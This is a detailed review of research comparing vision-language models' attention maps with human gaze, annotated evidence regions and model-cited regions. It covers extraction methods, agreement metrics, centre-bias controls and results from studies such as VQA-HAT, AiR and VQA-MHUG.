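# Do vision-language models attend to the evidence for their answers? Attention maps compared with human gaze, annotated regions and model-cited regions

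## How attention maps are made and compared with evidence regions

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text. One of its standard tasks is visual question answering (VQA), in which it answers a written question about an image. A correct answer does not show whether the model used the image, or which part it used. Asked the color of a banana, for example, a model can answer "yellow" from what it learned about bananas in training. Researchers therefore map the model's internal computation onto the image and check whether the maps cover the evidence.

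A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a kitchen with a wall clock a little above the middle and asked, "What time does the clock show?" While generating its answer, "ten past four", the model gives every earlier piece of its input an attention weight, a number that sets how much that piece contributes to the next step. The weights on the image, laid out over the photograph, form an attention map.

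Researchers compare such a map with three kinds of reference. A human attention map shows where an eye tracker records people looking, or which blurred regions they uncover with a mouse, while they answer the same question. An annotated evidence region is the part of the image that contains what one needs to answer, which an annotator marks, for example with a box around the clock. A model-cited region is a location the model gives in its own output, as a point, a box or a named object. The three can mark different parts of the image, because people also look at faces and the middle of the picture, and a model may cite something other than the clock, such as the fruit bowl.

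### From image to visual tokens

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps from image to answer. The model cuts the image into a grid of patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector. A connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, producing vectors called visual tokens. The visual tokens go in front of the question. The language model then writes its answer one text token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each from everything before it.

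The method for mapping visual tokens back to places in the photograph depends on the model. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so each cell of its attention map covers four encoder positions. Older models such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a connector whose tokens each draw on the whole image. For those models, Zhang and colleagues multiply the attention weights from the answer to the visual tokens by the weights from the visual tokens to the image patches.

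Qwen3-VL feeds image information into its language model more than once. It takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the visual tokens at the language model's first three layers, a design known as DeepStack. An attention weight on a position covers everything that has entered there, so the map does not show how much each source contributed. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) separated the contributions experimentally in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They recoloured one object in a photograph, gave the recoloured version to only one of the entry points, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entries carried the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters, changing only the input changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and changing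 only the later entries changed none. The original model adds its later features after the first layer has computed its attention, so a first-layer map of that model cannot reflect the features its colour answers mostly depend on.

A visual token also holds information from outside its own patch, because the encoder mixes information across the image and the language model then mixes it further. The token at a clock's position, for example, may carry information about the shelf beside it. An attention map therefore shows which positions the model attended to, but not what information it took from them.

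### From attention weights to a single map

The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In a given head, the token doing the attending supplies a query vector $q$. Every token $j$ that it can draw on supplies a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The attention weight on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

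where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens available. This is the softmax function: it makes every weight positive and makes them add up to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, point out that the weights depend only on queries and keys, while what a head passes on depends on the values too. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing.

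A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is useful, and some of the weight falls on attention sinks, tokens that receive high attention whatever the question. The weights also cover text tokens, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that image tokens consistently receive less attention per token than text tokens. Researchers have to decide whether to rescale the image tokens' weights to add up to one before scoring an attention map.

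A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 attention maps for every token it generates. Researchers usually publish only one map, which they produce through a series of choices.

Two properly made attention maps of the same answer can differ a good deal if they measure attention from different tokens. Zhang and colleagues use the position from which the model starts its answer. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) pools attention over all the answer's tokens. For models that write out their reasoning first, Raghu and Pandev's *Don't Blink* (2026) samples seven positions between the first word of reasoning and the last word of the answer, and shows that attention to the evidence falls along the way.

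The choice of layer matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues report that the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, while deeper layers, around 16 to 26, concentrate on small regions. Raghu and Pandev measured how well each layer's attention picks out annotated evidence. The best layers were the lowest, 0 to 5, in two Qwen3-VL models and 15 to 20 in GLM-4.6V-Flash, so a layer range copied from one model to another can miss the relevant attention entirely. Raghu and Pandev link the difference to where visual features enter each model. *RECAP* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5-VL and two other models, the lowest layers carry mainly positional structure, the middle layers contain the useful attention to the image, and the topmost layers are noisy. This is consistent with Raghu and Pandev's explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL lacks Qwen3-VL's extra entry points for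 visual features. The match is only suggestive, though, because *RECAP* measured how much attention goes to the image as a whole, not where on the image it lands.

Heads within a layer differ too. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* shows that in layer 6 of the smallest Qwen3-VL, one head's attention pattern closely matches the relevant region, while several others have patterns unrelated to the task. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that fewer than 9% of heads track the region being described.

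The simplest way to combine attention maps is to average them over every head and layer. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) do this in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, then project the result back onto the patch grid. If only a few heads carry the relevant pattern, averaging is likely to obscure it, and Raghu and Pandev reject averaging over all layers for that reason. But in *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), where the task is to find the part of an object that a person would use for some action, the average over all layers and heads beat every single-layer and single-head map.

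The common alternative is to choose layers by their performance. Both Liu and colleagues and Raghu and Pandev score every layer on about 100 images with annotated evidence boxes. One study keeps the top 10% of layers, and the other keeps the best block of six. The calibration set is small and need not overlap with the test images. Because the layers are chosen for their agreement with the evidence boxes, a high score shows only that some part of the model separates the evidence from the rest of the image. Most of the model may not.

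### Rollout, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted relevance

Three methods go beyond reading off the weights of a layer, and later comparisons use all of them.

**Attention rollout** combines attention from all layers of a model. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a token partly keeps its own content. To account for this, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) averages each layer's attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix, $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Each entry in the product estimates how much of an input token reaches a given position in the final layer. In a six-layer text model, final-layer rollout weights had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. That model had no causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Abnar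 and Zuidema warn that with such a mask, rollout is biased towards the start of the input. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative vision-language model, large artefacts appeared instead at the last two image patches. Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer the model's probabilities favour, because it does not use those probabilities.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed **Grad-CAM** for convolutional networks, the image models of the time. The last convolutional layer of these networks produces a stack of feature maps $F^k$, each a coarse grid over the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen answer's score $y$, which measures how strongly small changes in each cell of each feature map would change $y$. The average gradient over a feature map gives its weight $w_k$, and the final map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k w_k F^k)$, where ReLU sets negative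 values to zero so that only support for the answer remains. The result is a gradient attribution map, on a 14 by 14 grid in the networks they used. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any answer with a differentiable score, so the map for "ten past four" can differ from the map for "noon" on the same photograph.

**Gradient-weighted relevance** combines the two ideas. Chefer and colleagues object that heads differ in importance, so a plain average over heads distorts the picture. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, drop negative products, and only then average over heads:

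$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

A relevance matrix $R$ begins as the identity, and each layer updates it by $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$. The map is the row of $R$ for the answering token, restricted to the visual tokens. Chefer and colleagues tested the method on transformers older than today's generative ones. A later variant in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) sums the gradient-weighted attention over heads and a chosen range of layers. The paper also tests multiplying across layers, as rollout does, but chooses the sum by visual inspection because it captured "more interesting artifacts".

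### Scoring the agreement

Studies use several common scores for agreement between attention maps and evidence regions. These measure different properties, so the same map can score high on one and low on another.

**Rank correlation** (Spearman's) ranks the patches in each of two maps by value and correlates the rankings. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated maps. It suits comparisons with human attention maps because both maps have graded values. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so a few patches with extreme values can dominate it.

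**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch scores higher than a randomly chosen other patch, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and colleagues average attention over the heads of a layer, count every patch that overlaps an annotated box as evidence, and compare the scores of those patches with the rest. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a map gets a perfect 1.0 if every evidence patch receives even slightly more attention than every other patch.

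**Normalised scanpath saliency** (NSS) comes from eye-tracking research. It subtracts the map's mean from every cell, divides by the map's standard deviation, and averages the results over the places where people fixated. Chance is 0, and a score of 1 means that fixated cells average one standard deviation above the mean. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) note in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that NSS penalises attention in the wrong places, while AUROC is little affected by it as long as the values there are low.

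**Attention share** is the fraction of attention to the image that falls inside the evidence box. Large boxes receive more attention simply because they cover more of the image, so the share needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide the attention in the box by the average over all boxes of the same size in the image. Raghu and Pandev do not rescale the weights to sum to 1 over the image, so attention to text counts in the total. If the image receives 20% of the attention and the evidence box receives 35% of that, their measure gives 7%. It falls when attention shifts from the image to the text, even if the box's share of the image attention stays the same.

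**The pointing game**, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM, uses only the highest point of each map. A map counts as a hit if that point falls inside an annotated region, and the score is the percentage of hits.

Model-cited regions can be evaluated in the same way. *AnswerMap* (2026) asks a model to point at an object and then applies NSS and AUROC at that point. If the model cites a box, that box can be compared directly with an annotated one, without an attention map. In *LOCUS*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model draw a box around the object in question, then divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together.

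A small example shows how much the scores can differ. The kitchen photograph is divided into nine patches. The clock spans two of them, which receive attention weights of 0.20 and 0.15. A patch of bare wall in a top corner is an attention sink with a weight of 0.30. One patch beside the clock has a weight of 0.10, and the other five have 0.05 each.

The evidence region covers 22% of the image and receives 35% of the attention, about 1.6 times what an even spread would give it. AUROC compares each of the two clock patches with each of the seven other patches, giving 14 pairs. Each clock patch outranks every other patch except the corner, so AUROC is 12/14, or 0.86. The pointing game records a miss because the map's peak is in that corner, on the bare wall. We can now remove the sink and recompute these measures.

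| Score | All nine patches | Sink removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share of the evidence | 35% | 50% |
| Area share of the evidence | 22% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| NSS, with one fixation on each clock patch | 0.76 | 1.61 |
| Rank correlation with the evidence mask | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Peak inside the box | no | yes |

The model is the same across the columns, and NSS doubles because the sink had inflated both the mean and the standard deviation. The sink's corner position is realistic. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that attention peaks near image corners while human-annotated evidence tends to lie near the centre, so the patch with the highest attention usually falls outside the annotated region. The pointing game mostly detects sinks on such maps.

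Some corrections are less drastic than deletion. Zhang and colleagues run the model a second time with the instruction to write a general description of the image, then divide the first map by the second, patch by patch. Suppose the corner also gets 0.30 under that instruction and the other eight patches get 0.0875 each. The corner's relative attention is then 1.0, against 2.3 and 1.7 for the clock, so the peak moves into the box. The division removes attention that does not depend on the question, which includes some of the attention to the clock if a general description also draws attention there.

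Human references have a centre bias, since both people's gaze and the subjects of questions tend towards the middle of an image. Bylinskii and colleagues had 39 people look freely at each of 300 photographs. A central blob, identical for every image, predicted their fixations with an AUROC of 0.78, while a map made from a single person's fixations reached 0.80. A model could therefore score almost as well as one person's map on AUROC without processing the image. The gap was wider on NSS (0.92 for the blob against 1.65 for the single person) and on "shuffled" AUROC (0.51 against 0.64), which takes its comparison points from fixations on other images.

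A raw agreement score means little without a centre baseline and a human ceiling for comparison. The human ceiling is the agreement between one person's map and another's. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports each model's alignment as a percentage of a human upper bound, alongside a centre-map baseline averaged from fixations on the other images.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

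Even if a map passes all of these tests, covering the clock, the places people looked and the annotator's box, whether it explains the answer depends on what "explain" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

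Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-made labels, because both express what people think the model ought to have used.

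By that standard, agreement with human attention maps or annotated evidence regions measures plausibility. If the model read the time off the clock's reflection in the kettle, a map centred on the kettle would be faithful but would score badly. The comparisons are still useful for finding out whether a model's attention resembles a person's, or whether it reaches the needed part of the image at all.

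*AnswerMap* treats agreement between a map and the point the model cites as a test of faithfulness, arguing that it involves no human label and that a faithful map should be high where the model points. This meets the objection to human labels, but because one model produces both the map and the cited point, their agreement shows only that they are consistent. The model could cite a clock and have a map that peaks on it, yet answer "ten past" out of a habit of saying that about clocks in photographs. Ruling this out requires an intervention, such as deleting the region and asking again, which *AnswerMap* does in a separate test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Researchers have disputed whether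 attention weights can count as explanations since 2019.

Outside researchers can't compute attention maps for closed models, because the companies that sell access to them do not release attention weights or gradients. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) instead prompted GPT-4o to predict where visual attention would fall in a scene. The resulting map shows model-cited regions and carries no information about GPT-4o's attention weights. *AnswerMap* shows a closed model, GPT-6-sol, one strip of the image at a time and records the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the object is there, so this map also shows answers rather than attention. Almost all the evidence about attention itself therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and often from the smaller ones. The largest model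 Du and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion.

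## Early comparisons with human attention, 2016 to 2021

The vision-language models in the first comparisons were much simpler than today's. A convolutional network encoded the image, a recurrent network encoded the question, and a classifier picked an answer from a fixed list, usually of about a thousand. Some of these models had a dedicated attention module, which weighted each cell of a coarse grid over the image and passed the weighted sum on towards the classifier. Researchers could read an attention map directly from that module, without choosing among hundreds of attention heads. But nobody had recorded where people look when they answer the same questions, so researchers had nothing to compare the map with.

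### VQA-HAT and the deblurring task

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, recorded human attention with a computer mouse because eye tracking is expensive on a large scale. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them a question with a blurred photograph. Workers dragged the mouse over parts of the photograph to sharpen them, and repeated strokes sharpened the same spot further. The blur left enough visible for workers to guess where to start. The sharpened areas make up the human attention map, and the dataset is called VQA-HAT, for "Human ATtention".

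The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer when they thought they had uncovered enough. They often stopped too early. A worker asked how many players were visible in a picture of three might sharpen a region with two, answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version, workers also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for somebody else to answer. Workers who knew there were three players kept going until they had found them all. The third version added the original sharp photograph. Workers then had to imagine someone who could not see that photograph, and they found the task confusing.

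To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked the questions again. This group answered 75.2% correctly with the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third. The researchers adopted the second version, which came close to the 80.0% people reached with the original photographs. However, they did not test fully blurred images. People can answer some questions from the blur or from common sense, so it is unclear how much of the 78.7% depended on the sharpened regions.

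About 800 workers produced attention maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 question-image pairs in the VQA training set and 1,374 of the 121,512 in the validation set. The researchers collected three maps for each of these validation pairs so that they could use agreement between people as a ceiling for the models.

Das and colleagues then compared these maps with those from two attention models and a saliency model. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN) applies attention to the image twice. Hierarchical Co-Attention, then the top entry in the annual VQA Challenge, computes separate maps from the question's words, its phrases and the question as a whole. Neither attention model was trained to attend where people do. The saliency model, from 2009, predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, and does not take the question as input. Das and colleagues reduced every map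 to a 14 by 14 grid and compared them by rank correlation, because it ignores how peaked or diffuse a map is.

| Map compared with the human maps | All validation pairs | After the centre-bias control |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
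| Saliency model, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

Across all pairs, the attention maps matched human attention better than chance, but the map from the model that was not given the question matched it nearly twice as well. Das and colleagues also noticed that the more accurate of the two attention models (62.1% against 58.9%) had slightly higher agreement with people. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there were only two models and the more accurate one's word-level map scored below SAN's.

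### The centre-bias control

Much of the saliency model's score came from its emphasis on the centre of the image. Das and colleagues tested this with an artificial map that was weighted towards the centre and identical for every image. Its rank correlation was 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps. It therefore matched the human maps better than any VQA model's attention maps did, although it used neither the image nor the question. The human maps may favour the centre because the people who wrote the VQA questions were looking at the images and asked about prominent things.

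The researchers therefore removed every human map that correlated positively with the central blob and scored the models again on the rest. This reversed the order, as the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.063 while the best attention map's was still 0.114. Das and colleagues concluded that attention in VQA models follows the question in a way that general saliency doesn't.

This control is harsh because it keeps only the pairs where people uncovered the edges of the picture at least as much as the middle, and a centred map must do badly on those whatever else it contains. Partial correlation, a gentler method, keeps all the pairs and subtracts what the central blob explains. The three averages above (0.497, 0.877 and 0.458) give a partial correlation of about 0.22 for the saliency model. This figure is rough because it uses averages instead of individual images, but it suggests that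 the central blob doesn't explain all of the saliency model's agreement with people. The attention maps also lost most of their agreement under the harsh control, so they probably favoured the middle too. It is hard to say how poor 0.114 is without a human ceiling for the reduced set.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues noted at the end of their paper that the smallest region needed to answer a question isn't well defined in terms of pixels. Suppose the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and the animal is a cat. Any region that includes the cat is sufficient, up to the whole picture. The necessary region would be the smallest one that still allows an answer. But if someone blacks out random pixels of the cat, people can probably still recognise it from the rest, and could do so with a different set of pixels missing.

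A model can agree poorly with a human map and still attend to the relevant object. If the answer depends on a cat, for example, attention spread over the cat and the sofa and attention limited to the cat's head both cover the cat, but they get different scores against the same human map. The workers who made the human maps were also told to sharpen as little of the image as possible, and they earned more by finishing quickly. Models had no such constraints, so the instructions may account for some of the gap between the model's score of 0.26 and the human ceiling of 0.62.

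### Grad-CAM on the same maps

Selvaraju and colleagues used the same 1,374 validation pairs to test gradient attribution maps from a VQA model without an attention module. The average rank correlation with the human maps was 0.136, compared with zero for random maps. They called the model surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions, given that its training included no information about regions.

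However, a score of 0.136 is well below the central blob's 0.458, and Selvaraju and colleagues did not control for centre bias. A map that mildly favours the middle of the picture could score as high. Rank correlation also suits Grad-CAM poorly, because Grad-CAM sets all negative cells to zero and tied cells have no order to compare.

VQA-HAT and Grad-CAM maps also differ in purpose, because a VQA-HAT map is made for a question and a Grad-CAM map for one particular answer. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked for the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the map for "red" covered the lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the cap. Both maps are sensible, but they can't match a single human map equally well.

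### AiR: gaze and the steps of reasoning

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, used an eye tracker instead of a mouse. They objected that VQA-HAT workers had marked up blurred images after the fact, which may not reflect how people attend while working out an answer. They also pointed out that most VQA studies assume people answer correctly. So they recorded gaze and answers from the same 20 participants and checked whether the answers were correct.

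Chen and colleagues took their questions from GQA, a dataset of questions made by filling in templates from a list of each image's objects, attributes and relationships. They kept 1,422 questions on 987 images, all with relevant objects that covered at most 4% of the image, so that people had to search. Each participant read the question, saw the image in a headset for three seconds, and then answered. On average, 77.6% of the answers were correct. For the 934 questions that some participants answered correctly and others incorrectly, Chen and colleagues built a separate fixation map for each group.

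GQA supplies the steps that lead to each answer. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", the steps go from the jeans to the girl to the bag, and each step has its own annotated evidence regions. The AiR-E score measures attention to these regions. Like NSS, it is zero at chance, but it averages the standardised map over a box instead of over fixations. If any one of several objects would be enough, AiR-E uses the highest-scoring box. If a step needs several groups of objects, it takes the mean over the groups.

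The table gives the scores for four of the eight kinds of step. "Select" means finding objects of a named kind, "relate" means connecting objects by a relationship, "compare" means comparing an attribute across objects, and "query" means reading off an attribute such as colour.

| Step | People, correct answer | People, wrong answer | Model attending to objects | Model attending to grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
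| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

People who answered correctly had looked more at the evidence than people who answered wrongly, in all eight kinds of step. Centre bias doesn't explain this difference, because the two groups' average maps were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997). There were fewer wrong answers, though, so their maps are based on fewer fixations.

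Both model columns come from versions of one model, UpDown. In the object version, a detector first proposes boxes around things in the picture, and attention can go only to those boxes. In the grid version, attention can go anywhere, and it barely favoured the evidence. Some of the object version's advantage comes from the detector, because the evidence regions are also boxes around objects and the detector has already left out much of the background.

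Chen and colleagues then tested whether better attention went with better answers. For people, the correlation between AiR-E and accuracy was modest, at most 0.33. For the grid version, it was often near zero or negative (−0.17 for "relate"). The object version reached 0.33 on "query", slightly above people's 0.28, but showed almost no relationship on "select". The object version attended best on the "query" step, but there it gave the correct answer an average score of only 0.29, while 63% of people's answers were right. Chen and colleagues attributed this to weaker recognition, with the model attending to the object but failing to identify its colour or material.

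*Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, replaced the trained UpDown model's attention weights, first with random ones and then with weights computed from the annotated evidence. Random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39% and evidence weights raised it by 8.00%. Attention therefore affected the answers in this model, where the image reaches the classifier only through the weights. But the model kept most of its accuracy with random attention. The researchers point to guesses from common answers and to cases where a model attended to the wrong object but that object also happened to fit the answer.

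People and models also differed in the order in which they attended to the evidence. In the first second, people looked at little of the evidence. In the next, they moved to the objects needed for the early steps. In the last second, those who went on to answer correctly shifted to the objects needed for the later steps, while the others looked away from the evidence. Some models of the time also attended several times in a row. Chen and colleagues scored each pass separately and found no such progression. SAN's first pass already fell on the evidence for the fourth step, and its later passes added little.

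### VQA-MHUG: gaze on the question as well

All of these comparisons concern the image, but VQA models also attend to the words of the question. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) recorded human gaze on both. Its 49 participants read each question and then viewed the image, taking as long as they liked over each. The researchers chose 3,990 question-image pairs that are easy for people but hard for machines, and recorded three participants on each pair. In a version of the VQA-HAT check, they masked 300 images to show only the fixated regions. Two new participants answered 62.4% of these correctly, compared with 63.9% for the people who had seen the full images.

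Sood and colleagues compared the gaze maps with the attention maps of five winners and runners-up of the VQA Challenge from 2017 to 2020, again by rank correlation on a 14 by 14 grid. Attention maps were harder to extract from MCAN, the most recent model and a transformer, because it's unclear how the weights in its inner layers relate to the original image. They therefore used only its final attention layer, which condenses each input into a single vector. They trained every model twelve times from different random starting points and averaged over the best nine.

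| Model | Accuracy | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid cells | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, objects | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Among the four models that attend to detected objects, the more accurate ones attended to the image more as people did, as in 2016. The grid version of MCAN was the most accurate of the five models but agreed least with people, scoring 0.509. A central blob scored 0.473 against individual participants' maps, and one participant's map scored 0.769 against another's. The grid version's small lead over the blob may be even smaller than it looks, because the researchers scored the models against the average of three people's maps, which is smoother than any one person's.

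For three of the five models, attention to the words of the question had a correlation slightly below zero with people's attention, so it was almost nothing like how people read.

Averages like these can hide what happens on individual questions, so Sood and colleagues also fitted a regression for each model. It predicted the score of the model's answer to each question from the agreement on the text, the agreement on the image, and their interaction. Higher agreement on the text went with better answers in all five models. Agreement on the image was a significant predictor in three: Pythia, BAN, and the grid version of MCAN, which had the strongest relationship. Pythia's result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

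The regression doesn't establish Sood and colleagues' conclusion that making models read questions more as people do would improve their accuracy. Short, plain questions may be easier both to answer and to attend to as people do, so accuracy and agreement with people could rise together without one causing the other. Because the regression includes an interaction term, the text coefficient describes questions where agreement on the image is zero, but typical agreement on the image was above 0.5. Comparisons between models show no sign of the effect. Pythia and MFB agreed with people best on the text but were less accurate than either version of MCAN. Experiments that train models on human attention maps, including those from VQA-HAT, come closer to testing the causal claim.

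### Two different references

VQA-HAT maps and gaze maps are both called human attention, but people produce them differently. A VQA-HAT worker given the question about the kitchen clock already knows that the answer is "ten past four". The worker uncovers only the clock, because that is all anyone else would need to see to answer the question. An eye tracker might record the same person starting in the middle of the picture and glancing at a face and the fruit bowl before settling on the clock.

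The longer AiR study shows how much of gaze is exploration of this kind. Chen and colleagues compared gaze maps for different questions about the same image, using 299 images that each had at least two questions. The rank correlation was 0.709, so people looked at largely the same places whatever the question was. The correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as the question began to affect where people looked. Gaze was also most central at the start, partly because every participant had to begin at the centre of the image. A model could therefore match such a map well even if it ignored the question.

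Sood and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference directly, on images that the datasets share. Their gaze maps had a rank correlation of 0.710 with AiR's gaze maps, 0.612 with VQA-HAT, and 0.634 with SALICON, a set of mouse maps from people who moved the cursor freely over the picture with no question to answer. The VQA-HAT workers knew the question, but their maps were no closer than SALICON's to the gaze of people answering it.

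Using a mouse may account for some of the difference. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared mouse maps and eye fixations on the same 700 images. Predicting one person's map from everyone else's gave a shuffled AUROC of 0.76 for eyes and 0.61 for mice, and pooling data from 90 mouse users did not match data from 15 people with an eye tracker. The two measures differed most in the background. Eye fixations were also more concentrated on faces and text, and mouse activity on things people could touch, taste or operate. The study found mouse data acceptable for training saliency models but less reliable for evaluating them. Participants were viewing pictures in general, so the results apply only partly to question answering.

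VQA-HAT workers chose regions deliberately, so for studying evidence their choices have an advantage over gaze, which includes much more looking around. Their choices are also further from what happens while a person works out an answer. Low agreement with VQA-HAT means that a model's attention differs from what a person would pass on to someone else as enough to answer, while low agreement with gaze means that it differs from how people search.

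Rank correlations between model and human attention, computed on the same size of grid, rose from about 0.25 in 2016 to as much as 0.60 in 2021. This rise does not by itself show that models had come to attend more as people do, because the later studies differed in two other ways. They compared models with gaze instead of uncovered regions, and gaze is more central and more consistent from person to person. Most of the later models also attended only to objects that a detector had already picked out. Separating these effects would require scoring the same models against both kinds of map.

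## Comparisons of current models with human gaze

The models that researchers compared with human attention up to 2021 differed in training, image encoder and attention module at once, so nobody could say which difference brought one model's maps closer to gaze than another's. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues separate two of these factors in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four small captioning models on the same data with the same settings, and varied only the image encoder and the part that writes the text.

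The image encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention to relate image patches to one another. The text decoder was either a Transformer, which today's language models use, or an LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates a running summary with each word. Both decoders attend to a 14 by 14 grid over the image, so all four encoder-decoder pairs produce maps of the same size.

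### Gaze during captioning

Forty-nine students looked at 200 photographs that each showed at least one person. In the Social task, 27 students picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. In the Describe task, the other 22 described the whole scene. The models learned to write captions for both tasks.

Christian and colleagues averaged each model's attention over all the words of its caption. An LSTM decoder has a single attention module, so this gives one map per photograph. The Transformer decoders have 32 heads each, so the researchers used four fifths of the photographs to select the head whose maps best matched human gaze, and scored that head on the rest. The score is the rank correlation between the model's map and each participant's gaze. The average correlation between pairs of participants, which serves as the human ceiling, was only 0.27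 in the Social task and 0.25 in the Describe task. The table gives scores as percentages of this ceiling, before and after controlling for people's average gaze on the other photographs with a partial correlation.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
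| CNN with Transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with Transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Annotated outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The LSTM decoders agreed with human gaze more than the Transformer decoders did, with either encoder and in both tasks, even though the Transformers had the advantage of a choice among 32 heads. Decoder type explained 43% of the variance in agreement, and encoder type explained 9%. But the Transformer decoders are also larger and deeper, so the design of the attention mechanism may not be the only cause of the difference.

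In the Describe task, no trained model beat the average gaze on other photographs, and in the Social task, none beat plain outlines of the people. The centre control lowered every model's score. With this control, the LSTMs still scored higher than the Transformers with the same encoders in all four comparisons, but the difference was no longer statistically significant for the CNN encoder in the Describe task.

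### How an almost flat map can score well

An agreement of 89% suggests a model that picks out nearly the same things as a person, but the LSTM maps pick out almost nothing. Christian and colleagues measured how widely each map spreads its attention with the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i a_i \log a_i}{\log 196}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention on cell $i$ of the grid. $H$ is 1 when attention is the same everywhere and 0 when it all falls on one cell, and $196^H$ gives the effective number of cells attended to. People's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 cells in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The Transformer maps covered 91 to 148. The LSTM maps, with $H$ around 0.999, covered about 195 of the 196. Averaging over the words of a caption evens out a map, but a dozen sharply focused maps would hardly add up to one this flat.

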